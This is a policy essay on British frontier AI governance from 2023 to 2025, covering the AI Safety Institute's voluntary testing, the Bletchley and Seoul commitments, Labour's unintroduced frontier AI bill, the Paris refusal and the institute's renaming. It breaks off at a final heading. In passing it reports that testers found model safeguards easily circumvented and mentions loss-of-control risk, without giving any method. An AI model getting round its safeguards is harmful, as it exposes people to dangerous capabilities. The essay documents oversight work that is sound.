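# Testing over prohibition: British frontier AI policy under the Starmer government and after

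## What Labour inherited in July 2024

British policy on the most powerful AI models dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a state body to test them and decided not to legislate yet. In July 2024 Labour won a general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building such models, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. No bill to create those rules reached Parliament before Andy Burnham succeeded him in 2026. Testing over prohibition may have become a doctrine that both main parties share, or it may have been a default that held while nobody legislated. Deciding between these requires knowing what the Conservatives left behind and how committed they were to each part of it.

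### Frontier AI and the ways a state can deal with it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. A model can drop out of this category when better ones come out.

In pre-release testing, outside testers examine a model before its developer makes it available. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, does this testing. It described its methods three months after opening (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Testers start with large sets of questions on dangerous subjects, which give a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do. If the answers look worrying, specialists spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Other studies examine how much more harm a bad actor could do with the model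 than with a search engine, or give the model a web browser and other tools to see how much it can do by itself.

The institute's early results showed that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another exercise, users got past a model's safeguards straight away with basic prompting. The institute could not test every model, so it chose them by their likely danger, based partly on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to release them.

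Whether a company has to take part in testing depends on the legal arrangement. Under voluntary access, a developer agrees to let testers in and can later refuse, because no law compels it. A statutory power comes from an Act of Parliament, and a company that defies it can face a penalty. A prohibition is a legal ban on building, releasing or using some kind of AI, regardless of how a particular system performs in tests. A law that makes testing compulsory is not a prohibition, so a government could pass one and still prefer testing to prohibition.

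Sunak's policy put evaluation first. The state would test frontier models and publish evidence, either before restricting them by law or instead of doing so, and the difference between the two matters a great deal.

### Sunak's case for waiting

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) listed risks ranging from help with chemical weapons to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. He then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

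He gave two reasons for only testing models. The first, which he called "a point of principle", was that his government believed in innovation and would always have a presumption in favour of encouraging it. The second, a practical one, was that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Learning more about AI does not weaken the general presumption, although strong enough evidence could overcome it in a given case. The practical reason does weaken with every model the state examines, and it would disappear if testing worked.

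But Sunak did not want AI companies "marking their own homework". He pointed out that the only people checking AI models for safety were their developers, who were also competing to build the best ones fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. So he announced the institute, which would grow out of a government taskforce that already had £100 million.

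### What Bletchley settled

A week later ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that frontier models could do serious, "even catastrophic" harm. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. The text contains no ban and no limit that a government promised to enforce.

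On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, is much softer. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments would "plan" to invest in testing and share results. No company undertook in the statement to submit a particular model to anyone.

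The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed *within their own countries*, and most of the companies present were American. The statement preserved each government's duty to protect its citizens from models released on its territory, but it gave Britain no claim to early access to American models.

British access therefore rested on company goodwill. According to the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), leading developers had pledged to give the earlier taskforce priority access, and ministers would now "seek" the same for the institute. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator, would have no responsibility for release decisions, and would not offer its evaluations as a pass/fail test.

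Part of the reason was that ministers doubted existing methods could ever justify certifying a model as safe, and a tester that cannot certify safety is badly placed to issue licences. That doubt does not rule out stopping a model that a test shows to be dangerous, but the government offered little for that case. The institute would discuss safety measures with the developer and work with existing regulators.

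### A law, but later

A British government sets out its legislative plans for a session of Parliament, usually about a year, in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out. A planned law starts as a bill, a draft that normally has to pass both the Commons and the Lords before royal assent makes it an Act. Promises in the speech have no legal force, so ministers can announce a bill and never introduce it.

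The King's Speech of November 2023 had no AI bill. A month later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, pressed the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on the omission. In a white paper that March, her department had proposed a legal duty on existing regulators to take account of its AI principles, and Clark asked what harm a one-clause bill creating that duty could do. Donelan replied that it would be peculiar to legislate on that alone, and that the issue was timing. She said every nation would eventually have to legislate, but a law takes about a year to pass in Britain and the next models were due within six months.

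This argument is persuasive as a case for opening the institute quickly but weaker as a case against a bill, since slow legislation is also a reason to start drafting early. The committee had already warned that no AI law was likely before late 2025 if ministers let the session pass without acting.

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which the UK government published in February, gives the fullest account of the Conservative position. Ministers said that the challenges of AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". They suggested that a British law might cover only the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, identified by training compute and scores on capability tests, with thresholds that could change as the technology did. Possible duties covered transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance.

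They also listed conditions. The government would consider binding measures only if

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk;
- it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- it was confident that compulsion would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

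That is a demanding list, and ministers themselves would judge whether it had been met. They set no date or measurable trigger. They did acknowledge that relying on promises had weaknesses, because competition between developers was intense, commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms reached the frontier.

### The Seoul commitments

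The last piece of the inheritance was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the day before Sunak called the election. They signed at a second summit, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories.

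Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. It also promised to assess its models against that threshold before release and, where appropriate, during training. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

This is the nearest that anything in Sunak's policy came to a prohibition, and it was a promise by the companies about their own conduct. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, reproduces, describes the commitments as voluntary. The companies set the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. They take advice from "home governments" where appropriate, meaning the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the sixteen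 had its headquarters in Britain. (Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent is Californian.)

Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines", though governments had not yet agreed that they must not be crossed. Governments moved towards such limits the next day, when 27 nations agreed to work on proposals for shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, praised the companies' pledges and said they would obviously need regulation alongside them.

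### Four parts, held with different firmness

The evaluation-first stance breaks down into four parts, and the record of any later government can be checked against each.

| Part of the stance | What would count as a change | Position in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The state tests models | The institute closes or stops examining frontier models | A working institute with over 30 technical researchers |
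| Access is voluntary | An Act obliges developers to submit models | No such Act; access depends on company pledges |
| No authority can stop a release | A minister or regulator gains power to block or delay a model because of a safety test | No such power |
| Abroad, Britain prefers shared evidence to binding bans | Britain backs a binding international limit on frontier AI | Joint science, cooperation on testing, voluntary thresholds |

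State testing was the policy the Conservatives most clearly held as a principle. Sunak argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own products and that only a state can weigh threats to national security. These arguments did not depend on how much anyone knew about AI. His government called the AI Safety Institute permanent and promised to keep its yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, if the need continued.

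The Conservative government had also built an institute to test AI models. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the institute, the technology department employed one AI researcher. By the following May, he wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute had more than 30, had tested a frontier model before its release, and had a formal partnership with its American counterpart.

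The Sunak government seems to have preferred shared evidence abroad more for practical reasons than out of conviction. That approach suited a summit where Britain wanted both Washington and Beijing to sign. Sunak's stated "ultimate goal" was an international approach in which governments and their partners make sure systems are safe before release, which could one day require something firmer than a scientific report. His ministers did not object to all international rules on AI and were helping to negotiate a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but they never proposed a binding limit on frontier models.

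It is hard to say how Conservative ministers regarded the lack of any power to stop a model's release, but they seem to have left the matter for later. They chose to keep the AI Safety Institute out of release decisions, though none argued that the state should never be able to make them. The government's list of open questions in February 2024 included the stage at which it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

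The government presented voluntary access as provisional. Donelan and the February paper both treated promises as an interim measure while officials learned what a law should contain. Sunak held, as a matter of principle, a presumption against hasty rules, which left room for a law later.

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), its final report before the election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted reports that the institute was struggling to get access to developers' future models for testing, and called this, "if accurate, a major concern". It also cited a *Financial Times* report from April that officials had begun to draft legislation. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked ministers to set out the criteria that would trigger legislation and to report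 to Parliament every quarter on whether they had been met. The Conservatives lost office before responding, and Labour inherited a list of conditions for legislating but no agreed way to tell when they had been met.

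## The promised law on frontier AI, July 2024 to January 2025

Labour first promised a law on frontier AI on the day the Bletchley summit closed. Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would require companies to report to it before training any model above a certain capability threshold, and to have their safety tests independently overseen. As LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported, Sunak conceded the same day that the technology would probably need binding rules, but thought it was time to move quickly without them. The two parties already disagreed more about the timing of legislation than about the need for it.

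Kyle softened his plan as the election approached. In February 2024 he wanted to go "from a voluntary code to a statutory code", with companies handing over all their test data and telling officials what they were testing for (National Technology News, *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government*). Companies would still have to give notice of planned systems, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. By June he was telling an audience of technology executives that Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code". *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported that Kyle now wanted a law to maintain the standards companies had already accepted, so that any new entrant would have to meet them too.

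### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour's manifesto, as quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour was willing to prohibit a use of AI, but it proposed to regulate frontier models rather than ban them.

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

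The sentence on AI did not announce a bill. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets after the preceding sentence, which promises to end exploitative working practices, but names no bill after the sentence on AI. The programme had more than 35 bills, yet Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that ministers had not proposed any specific AI law. The background briefing notes did not list one either, as the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in *UK AI data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024).

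A bill on the list has a name, a published summary and a place in the government's plans for the session, so MPs can ask what has become of it. Ministers who have only promised to seek appropriate legislation can keep that promise all session without introducing a bill. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, offered an innocent explanation on the day: the government was new and perhaps had not had time to work out the detail. That seems fair for July, when the government was less than two weeks old, but it becomes less convincing with each month that follows.

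### What the bill would have done

Nine days later Kyle, by now technology secretary, said more firmly that the government intended to legislate. His written statement of 26 July, listed in UK Parliament records as *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), is the fullest official outline of the narrow bill, Labour's first plan for a short law on frontier developers. The law would apply to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models" and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", which presumably meant that companies would not have to resubmit models already on sale. People and businesses using AI would face no new rules. Kyle promised a consultation "shortly".

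At a *Financial Times* conference in November, Kyle said the voluntary testing agreement was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which repeats the newspaper's report. Computing reported that he assured technology firms the bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everyone adds their own clauses.

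Writing existing practice into law is attractive for a medium-sized market like Britain because companies that already comply have little reason to leave over the new rule. Such a law changes little for companies while they cooperate, but it matters if one of them stops or if a new company never cooperates.

The other half of the bill concerned the institute. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament. Kyle wanted to put it on a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act would establish it and set its remit. He also wanted to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That would have separated the tester from the department responsible for attracting AI investment. Neither change would by itself have given the institute power over companies,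 because a statutory body may still have to rely on requests.

It is much less clear what companies would have had to submit. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* described a bill that would have required them to provide their models to the institute for testing. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, also described a law that would mandate safety testing. But in opposition, Kyle had mostly talked about test data, which is a lighter demand. Officials can use a company's results to check its work, but they need the model itself to run tests the company never thought of or preferred to avoid.

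On 21 November 2024, a couple of weeks after Kyle's speech, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government would impose binding requirements on the companies building the most advanced models. Later in the speech, which Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) reproduces, he addressed mandatory safety testing and said he thought the existing voluntary model, which big companies wanted to take part in, was "the correct one". Hersey (2024), in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*, took this to mean that testing might remain voluntary even after the institute gained a statutory basis.

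The two ministers' statements can be reconciled. The law could have imposed other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, without requiring testing. Or Vallance may have spoken loosely at the end of a long debate. But his remark is consistent with the government's reply to the Commons science committee in January 2025. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* reports that ministers told the committee a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". Compulsory testing was probably the plan, since Kyle was the senior minister and most of the press followed his version, but it does not look like settled policy.

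Other parts of the design were open too:

- Ministers never fixed which models the law would catch. They meant to consult on that, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). From outside government, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, later suggested a threshold of training compute, for example 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which they thought officials would need to adjust and supplement with other measures.
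- They did not say when the duty would begin. Kyle's early idea of a report before training is absent from his July statement.
- It was unclear which promises would become law. The Bletchley statement held little that could be made binding, so officials would have had to write a testing duty more or less from scratch. The Seoul commitments mainly concern the companies' own assessments.
- Ministers named no penalty for refusing, and no power to delay or block a model.
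- Nobody explained how the law would reach developers abroad. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, argued that it had to, since the companies are scattered around the world, and that the debate on the bill had relatively neglected the question.

The deadline was also vague. Tech Monitor took Kyle to mean that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, but according to the report on Slashdot, he promised it in the current parliament, which could run until 2029.

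### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company wants to release a finished model in a month. Its own tests suggest that the model gives a novice substantial help in developing a biological weapon.

Under voluntary access, the company first decides whether to let the institute test the model. The worrying result may prompt it to seek a second opinion or to keep outsiders away. It can refuse access or limit it to a few days. If it agrees, the institute runs its own tests. Suppose these confirm the danger and also show that a user can get round the safeguards in an afternoon. The testers tell the company and discuss what might fix the problem. The company then repairs the model, delays it or releases it as planned. If it signed the Seoul commitments, it should also hold the model to its own risk threshold, but nobody outside the company can enforce that. Officials can use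 what they learn to draft later rules, which the UK government gave as a purpose of such testing when it founded the institute.

Under Kyle's version of the narrow bill, the first step, submitting the model, becomes compulsory, and a company that refuses breaks the law. The second step also changes slightly, because testers who know a company cannot shut them out next time have less reason to soften what they tell it. On Vallance's account of testing, neither step changes.

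The company would still have decided whether to release its model. Ministers described no power for the institute, a regulator or a minister to hold the model back, so the company could have submitted it for testing, received an alarming report from the institute and released it on schedule without breaking the testing rule. WordDisk's *UK government's AI plan gives a glimpse*, a reposted commentary, suggests that regulators "could ask" companies for changes after examining a system, but the institute could already make such requests.

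The bill might have gone further in two ways. Parliament could have barred release until testing was complete, which would at least have delayed it by some weeks. Or it could have enacted the Seoul promise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, citing media reports, describes the bill as making companies' "existing voluntary AI safety commitments legally binding", and read literally that would include the promise not to deploy. A company that released a model above its own threshold would then have broken the law. This would have been an odd rule, because a cautious company with a low threshold would have run more legal risk than a careless one with a high threshold, unless the Act also set a minimum standard. Ministers never said they meant to do either.

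### How far it broke with the Conservatives

Robson's *King's Speech* (2024), published on the day of the speech, called the plan a "major shift" from Sunak's approach. A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next* instead described "significant continuity". Ritchie and colleagues argued that the pledge was not a radical departure, but that Labour was the first to be willing to replace voluntary commitments with concrete rules for frontier developers.

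There is a strong case that the bill's content continued Conservative policy. The law that Conservative ministers outlined in February 2024 was aimed at the same few developers, and they may have started preparing it. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives were preparing a law to make the existing commitments mandatory. Rumours are weak evidence, but these fit the *Financial Times* report of April 2024. The narrow bill would have changed only one of the four parts of the evaluation-first stance, voluntary access. It would have entrenched state testing without banning any model or proposing a binding limit abroad.

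Labour differed from the Conservatives in its reason for legislating. One of the Conservatives' conditions for a law was that ministers lacked confidence in the companies' voluntary commitments. Kyle wanted a law even though he said the voluntary code was working, which by the Conservative test was a reason to wait. He seems to have thought that commitments should be made binding while companies are still keeping them. There is a good deal to be said for that, because a law drafted after a company has abandoned its commitments arrives at least a year too late. The parties disagreed about when the state should compel companies, but the bill kept Sunak's position on whether it should prohibit.

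### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Alongside the frontier law, Kyle's July statement announced that he had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak, to work out how Britain could grow its AI industry and use AI in public services. Clifford's report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, most about computing power, data, skills and government purchasing.

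Clifford called Britain's "current pro-innovation approach" to regulation a source of strength and urged ministers to preserve it. His 23rd recommendation said the government should keep funding and expanding the institute's research, and that it was essential to clarify quickly how Britain would regulate frontier models. It also said any such regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built up. This advice is compatible with compulsory testing, but a cautious minister could use it to argue against compulsion, since companies had been cooperating with a body that could not compel them.

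Ministers agreed to the recommendation in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day. They said they would settle the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews and intended to make it a statutory body. DSIT would consult on legislation to protect the public from critical risks in the next generation of models. The response gave spring 2025 as the delivery date for these commitments. The consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly" in July had still not opened.

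Starmer launched the plan with a speech that did not mention the bill. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he said the previous government had been right to set up the institute, but criticised it for concentrating on safety and leaving the rest to the market. He also said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it", which is very close to Sunak's practical argument at the Royal Society. In his article introducing the plan, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, Starmer went a little further and promised to test AI "long before we regulate". At the time, his ministers were promising to consult on a law within months. They repeated the pledge of binding requirements in a statement to Parliament on 3 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, but still gave no date for a bill.

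## February 2025: the Paris refusal and the renamed institute

On 11 February 2025, eight days after ministers had repeated their pledge to Parliament, Britain declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third summit in the series Sunak had started at Bletchley. The United States also refused to sign. Three days later Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Critics read Britain's refusal and the new name as a turn towards Washington. If they were right, British policy on frontier AI depended a good deal on who was in the White House, which would count against calling it a doctrine.

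### What the signatories agreed

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. Starmer stayed away and sent Kyle. The closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. They agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
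- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation, without a few firms dominating the market;
- good effects on jobs and growth;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- better-coordinated international governance.

The practical measures included a platform to support public-interest AI projects, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories studying its effect on work. The signatories accepted no ban or enforceable limit. In a few lines on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" (roughly, misinformation).

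Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and Japan, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 are on the Paris list. The missing six are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several of the Bletchley countries as having refused by the end of the day, so Britain and the United States were not the only ones.

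### Measured against Bletchley

A government spokesperson gave Britain's reasons the same day. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had signed as host fifteen months earlier, is a fair guide to what it had previously found good enough.

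| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm from frontier models | Possible catastrophe, deliberate or accidental; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No mention |
| Loss of human control | A possible source of substantial risk | No mention |
| Testing | A strong responsibility on developers; governments to work on metrics and testing tools | No mention |
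| International governance | Existing forums, national approaches that may differ, more summits | Existing forums, a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |
| Inclusion and sustainability | Human rights, bias mitigation, the digital divide, the UN's development goals | The main subject |

The phrase "national security" appears in neither document. The security objection still fits, because the Bletchley declaration covered cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, and the Paris declaration omitted all three. People with no wish to please Washington made the same complaint. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was in Paris, told Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, that the declaration's only plan for achieving safety, an open and inclusive process, was "completely meaningless". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records that the Future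 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called on countries not to sign.

The objection that the Paris text lacked clarity on governance is weaker. The governments at Bletchley had also relied on existing forums and accepted that their policies might differ, and the Paris signatories at least pointed to two new UN bodies. Officials may have disliked that the Paris text listed many overlapping initiatives without deciding which should do what, but ministers did not explain what greater clarity would have looked like.

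Britain had also accepted plenty of language about inclusion in 2023. In Paris it signed separate agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce, as the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence*. It is therefore hard to argue that Britain objected to the summit's themes themselves.

The government described the declaration accurately, at least on security, but that does not fully explain why it refused to sign. The declaration was not binding and praised Britain's own summit, and governments often sign statements with little substance.

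### Was Britain following Washington?

The American objections were much blunter. Vice-President JD Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration's policy would favour workers. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were the European Union's rules on online content and data protection, but the warning applied to Kyle's plans as well, because most of the companies that Labour's narrow bill would have covered were American.

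Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Britain deferred to the United States. Reports of American unease about the words "sustainable and inclusive" were public on the Monday, the day before the refusal. That day Kyle told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City A.M.'s *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Donald Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that Britain might simply be trying to stay on the good side of Trump and American investors.

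"This isn't about the US," a No 10 spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He said the decision was about the national interest and the balance between opportunity and security. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reports that the communities minister, Alex Norris, gave a similar answer the next day when Sky News asked whether Britain had sided with the new US administration. Any government would say this, so the denials are weak evidence on their own. Starmer's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe because the press had reported the American objections at least a day earlier.

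Kyle's statements on the Monday are better evidence against deference. The Times reported, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, that he had pledged to go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies, and not to soften Britain's online safety rules to appease Washington. A minister mainly concerned with pleasing the White House would have kept quiet about both. Britain also backed the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, although "sustainable" was one of the words the Americans disliked. But withholding a signature is easier than passing a law, and ministers put the bill off that same month.

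### A preference for security

The refusal also makes sense if Labour wanted international talks on AI to be mainly about security and thought the Paris summit had drifted from that subject. Kyle presumably knew on the Tuesday that he would announce on the Friday that the institute was being reorganised around weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A government planning that change had little use for a declaration about energy and digital divides. Clark's answer to Parliament fits this explanation. She said Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security, but that the negotiators could not agree on every part.

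But ministers never disclosed what they had asked for. The minister responsible for AI told reporters on the day that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). When a peer asked in writing whether the government meant to suggest amendments, Lord Vallance repeated the two objections (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked him in the Lords which words Britain had wanted removed, and he promised to write to her with the precise details (Hansard, 2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross, answered a different peer in almost the same words the government had used in February (Twycross, 2025).

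If Britain had proposed a paragraph on biological weapons and France had turned it down, publishing that paragraph would have silenced many of the critics. Diplomatic courtesy might explain keeping it private for a few weeks, but less easily for five months. It seems most likely that Britain had a genuine complaint about security and that the American refusal made acting on it easy, even advantageous. If the United States had signed, Britain would probably have signed too and complained about the omissions.

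### Reactions to the refusal

Civil society groups mostly disliked the decision, and some also disliked the declaration. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. But the institute's director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits, which is close to the government's own complaint.

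Industry was divided too. Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Matt Warman, a former digital minister also at UKAI, told The Times that Britain was right to court American investment, but that the failure to agree on wording probably meant more disagreements to come. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, one of the companies Britain hoped to attract, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to prepare for threats from the technology and wanted more attention paid to safety.

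Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that many saw the refusal as a U-turn, given Labour's plans to regulate. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested it might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major shift in policy, since the government had not withdrawn its promise of statutory rules for the most powerful systems. The law firm's reading seems more accurate. In its diplomacy under Sunak, Britain had preferred shared evidence to binding bans, and the Paris summit hardly tested that preference because nobody there proposed a binding limit on frontier AI. Britain turned down a loose statement of aims and kept its existing policy on testing.

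In April, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was going backwards. Vallance said it was "most certainly not", and cited the renamed institute's work on evolving models and its links with similar bodies abroad.

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). His reasons for concern included findings by the institute that models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that users could get round the safeguards of every model it tested.

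He then described the testing as urgent scientific work to understand serious risks, "not a barrier to market access" or a blocker to innovation. This restated Sunak's position for an international audience three days after Vance's warning. Kyle had promised compulsory testing on the Monday, but in Munich he did not mention the bill.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the accompanying press release, and Kyle's speech together added four things to the institute's work:

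- a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images;
- a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, to assess scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses;
- closer work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre;
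- an instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The institute had already been concerned with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks since its foundation. In Munich, Kyle described collaboration with the defence laboratory as about to begin, but ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described it as existing work that would continue. The criminal misuse team was new, but the instruction to test models from everywhere may have mattered more, given that Kyle had opened his speech with the surprise caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

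### What left the remit, and what stayed

The government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

That is an overstatement, because the institute's work had centred on security but had also included bias. When Sunak set it up, he asked it to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had also invited applications for grants to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

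Kyle told Parliament that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations use AI safely and responsibly). As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models for bias. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms.

The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because accounts of the institute's earlier work do not show it policing anyone's speech. But Vance had demanded in Paris that AI be free of ideological bias and never be used for censorship. Kyle may have included the line partly to reassure Americans that British testers would not screen AI models for unacceptable opinions. If so, the line was a clearer gesture towards Washington than the refusal to sign.

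Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who remained chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. The institute kept its initials, its scientists and its place inside the department, and it still depended on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's model Claude could improve public services, and said it would seek similar deals with other leading companies. The department was now seeking Anthropic as a supplier and investor while its staff tested the company's models. Kyle had not yet carried out his plan to separate these roles.

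### What the institute went on to study

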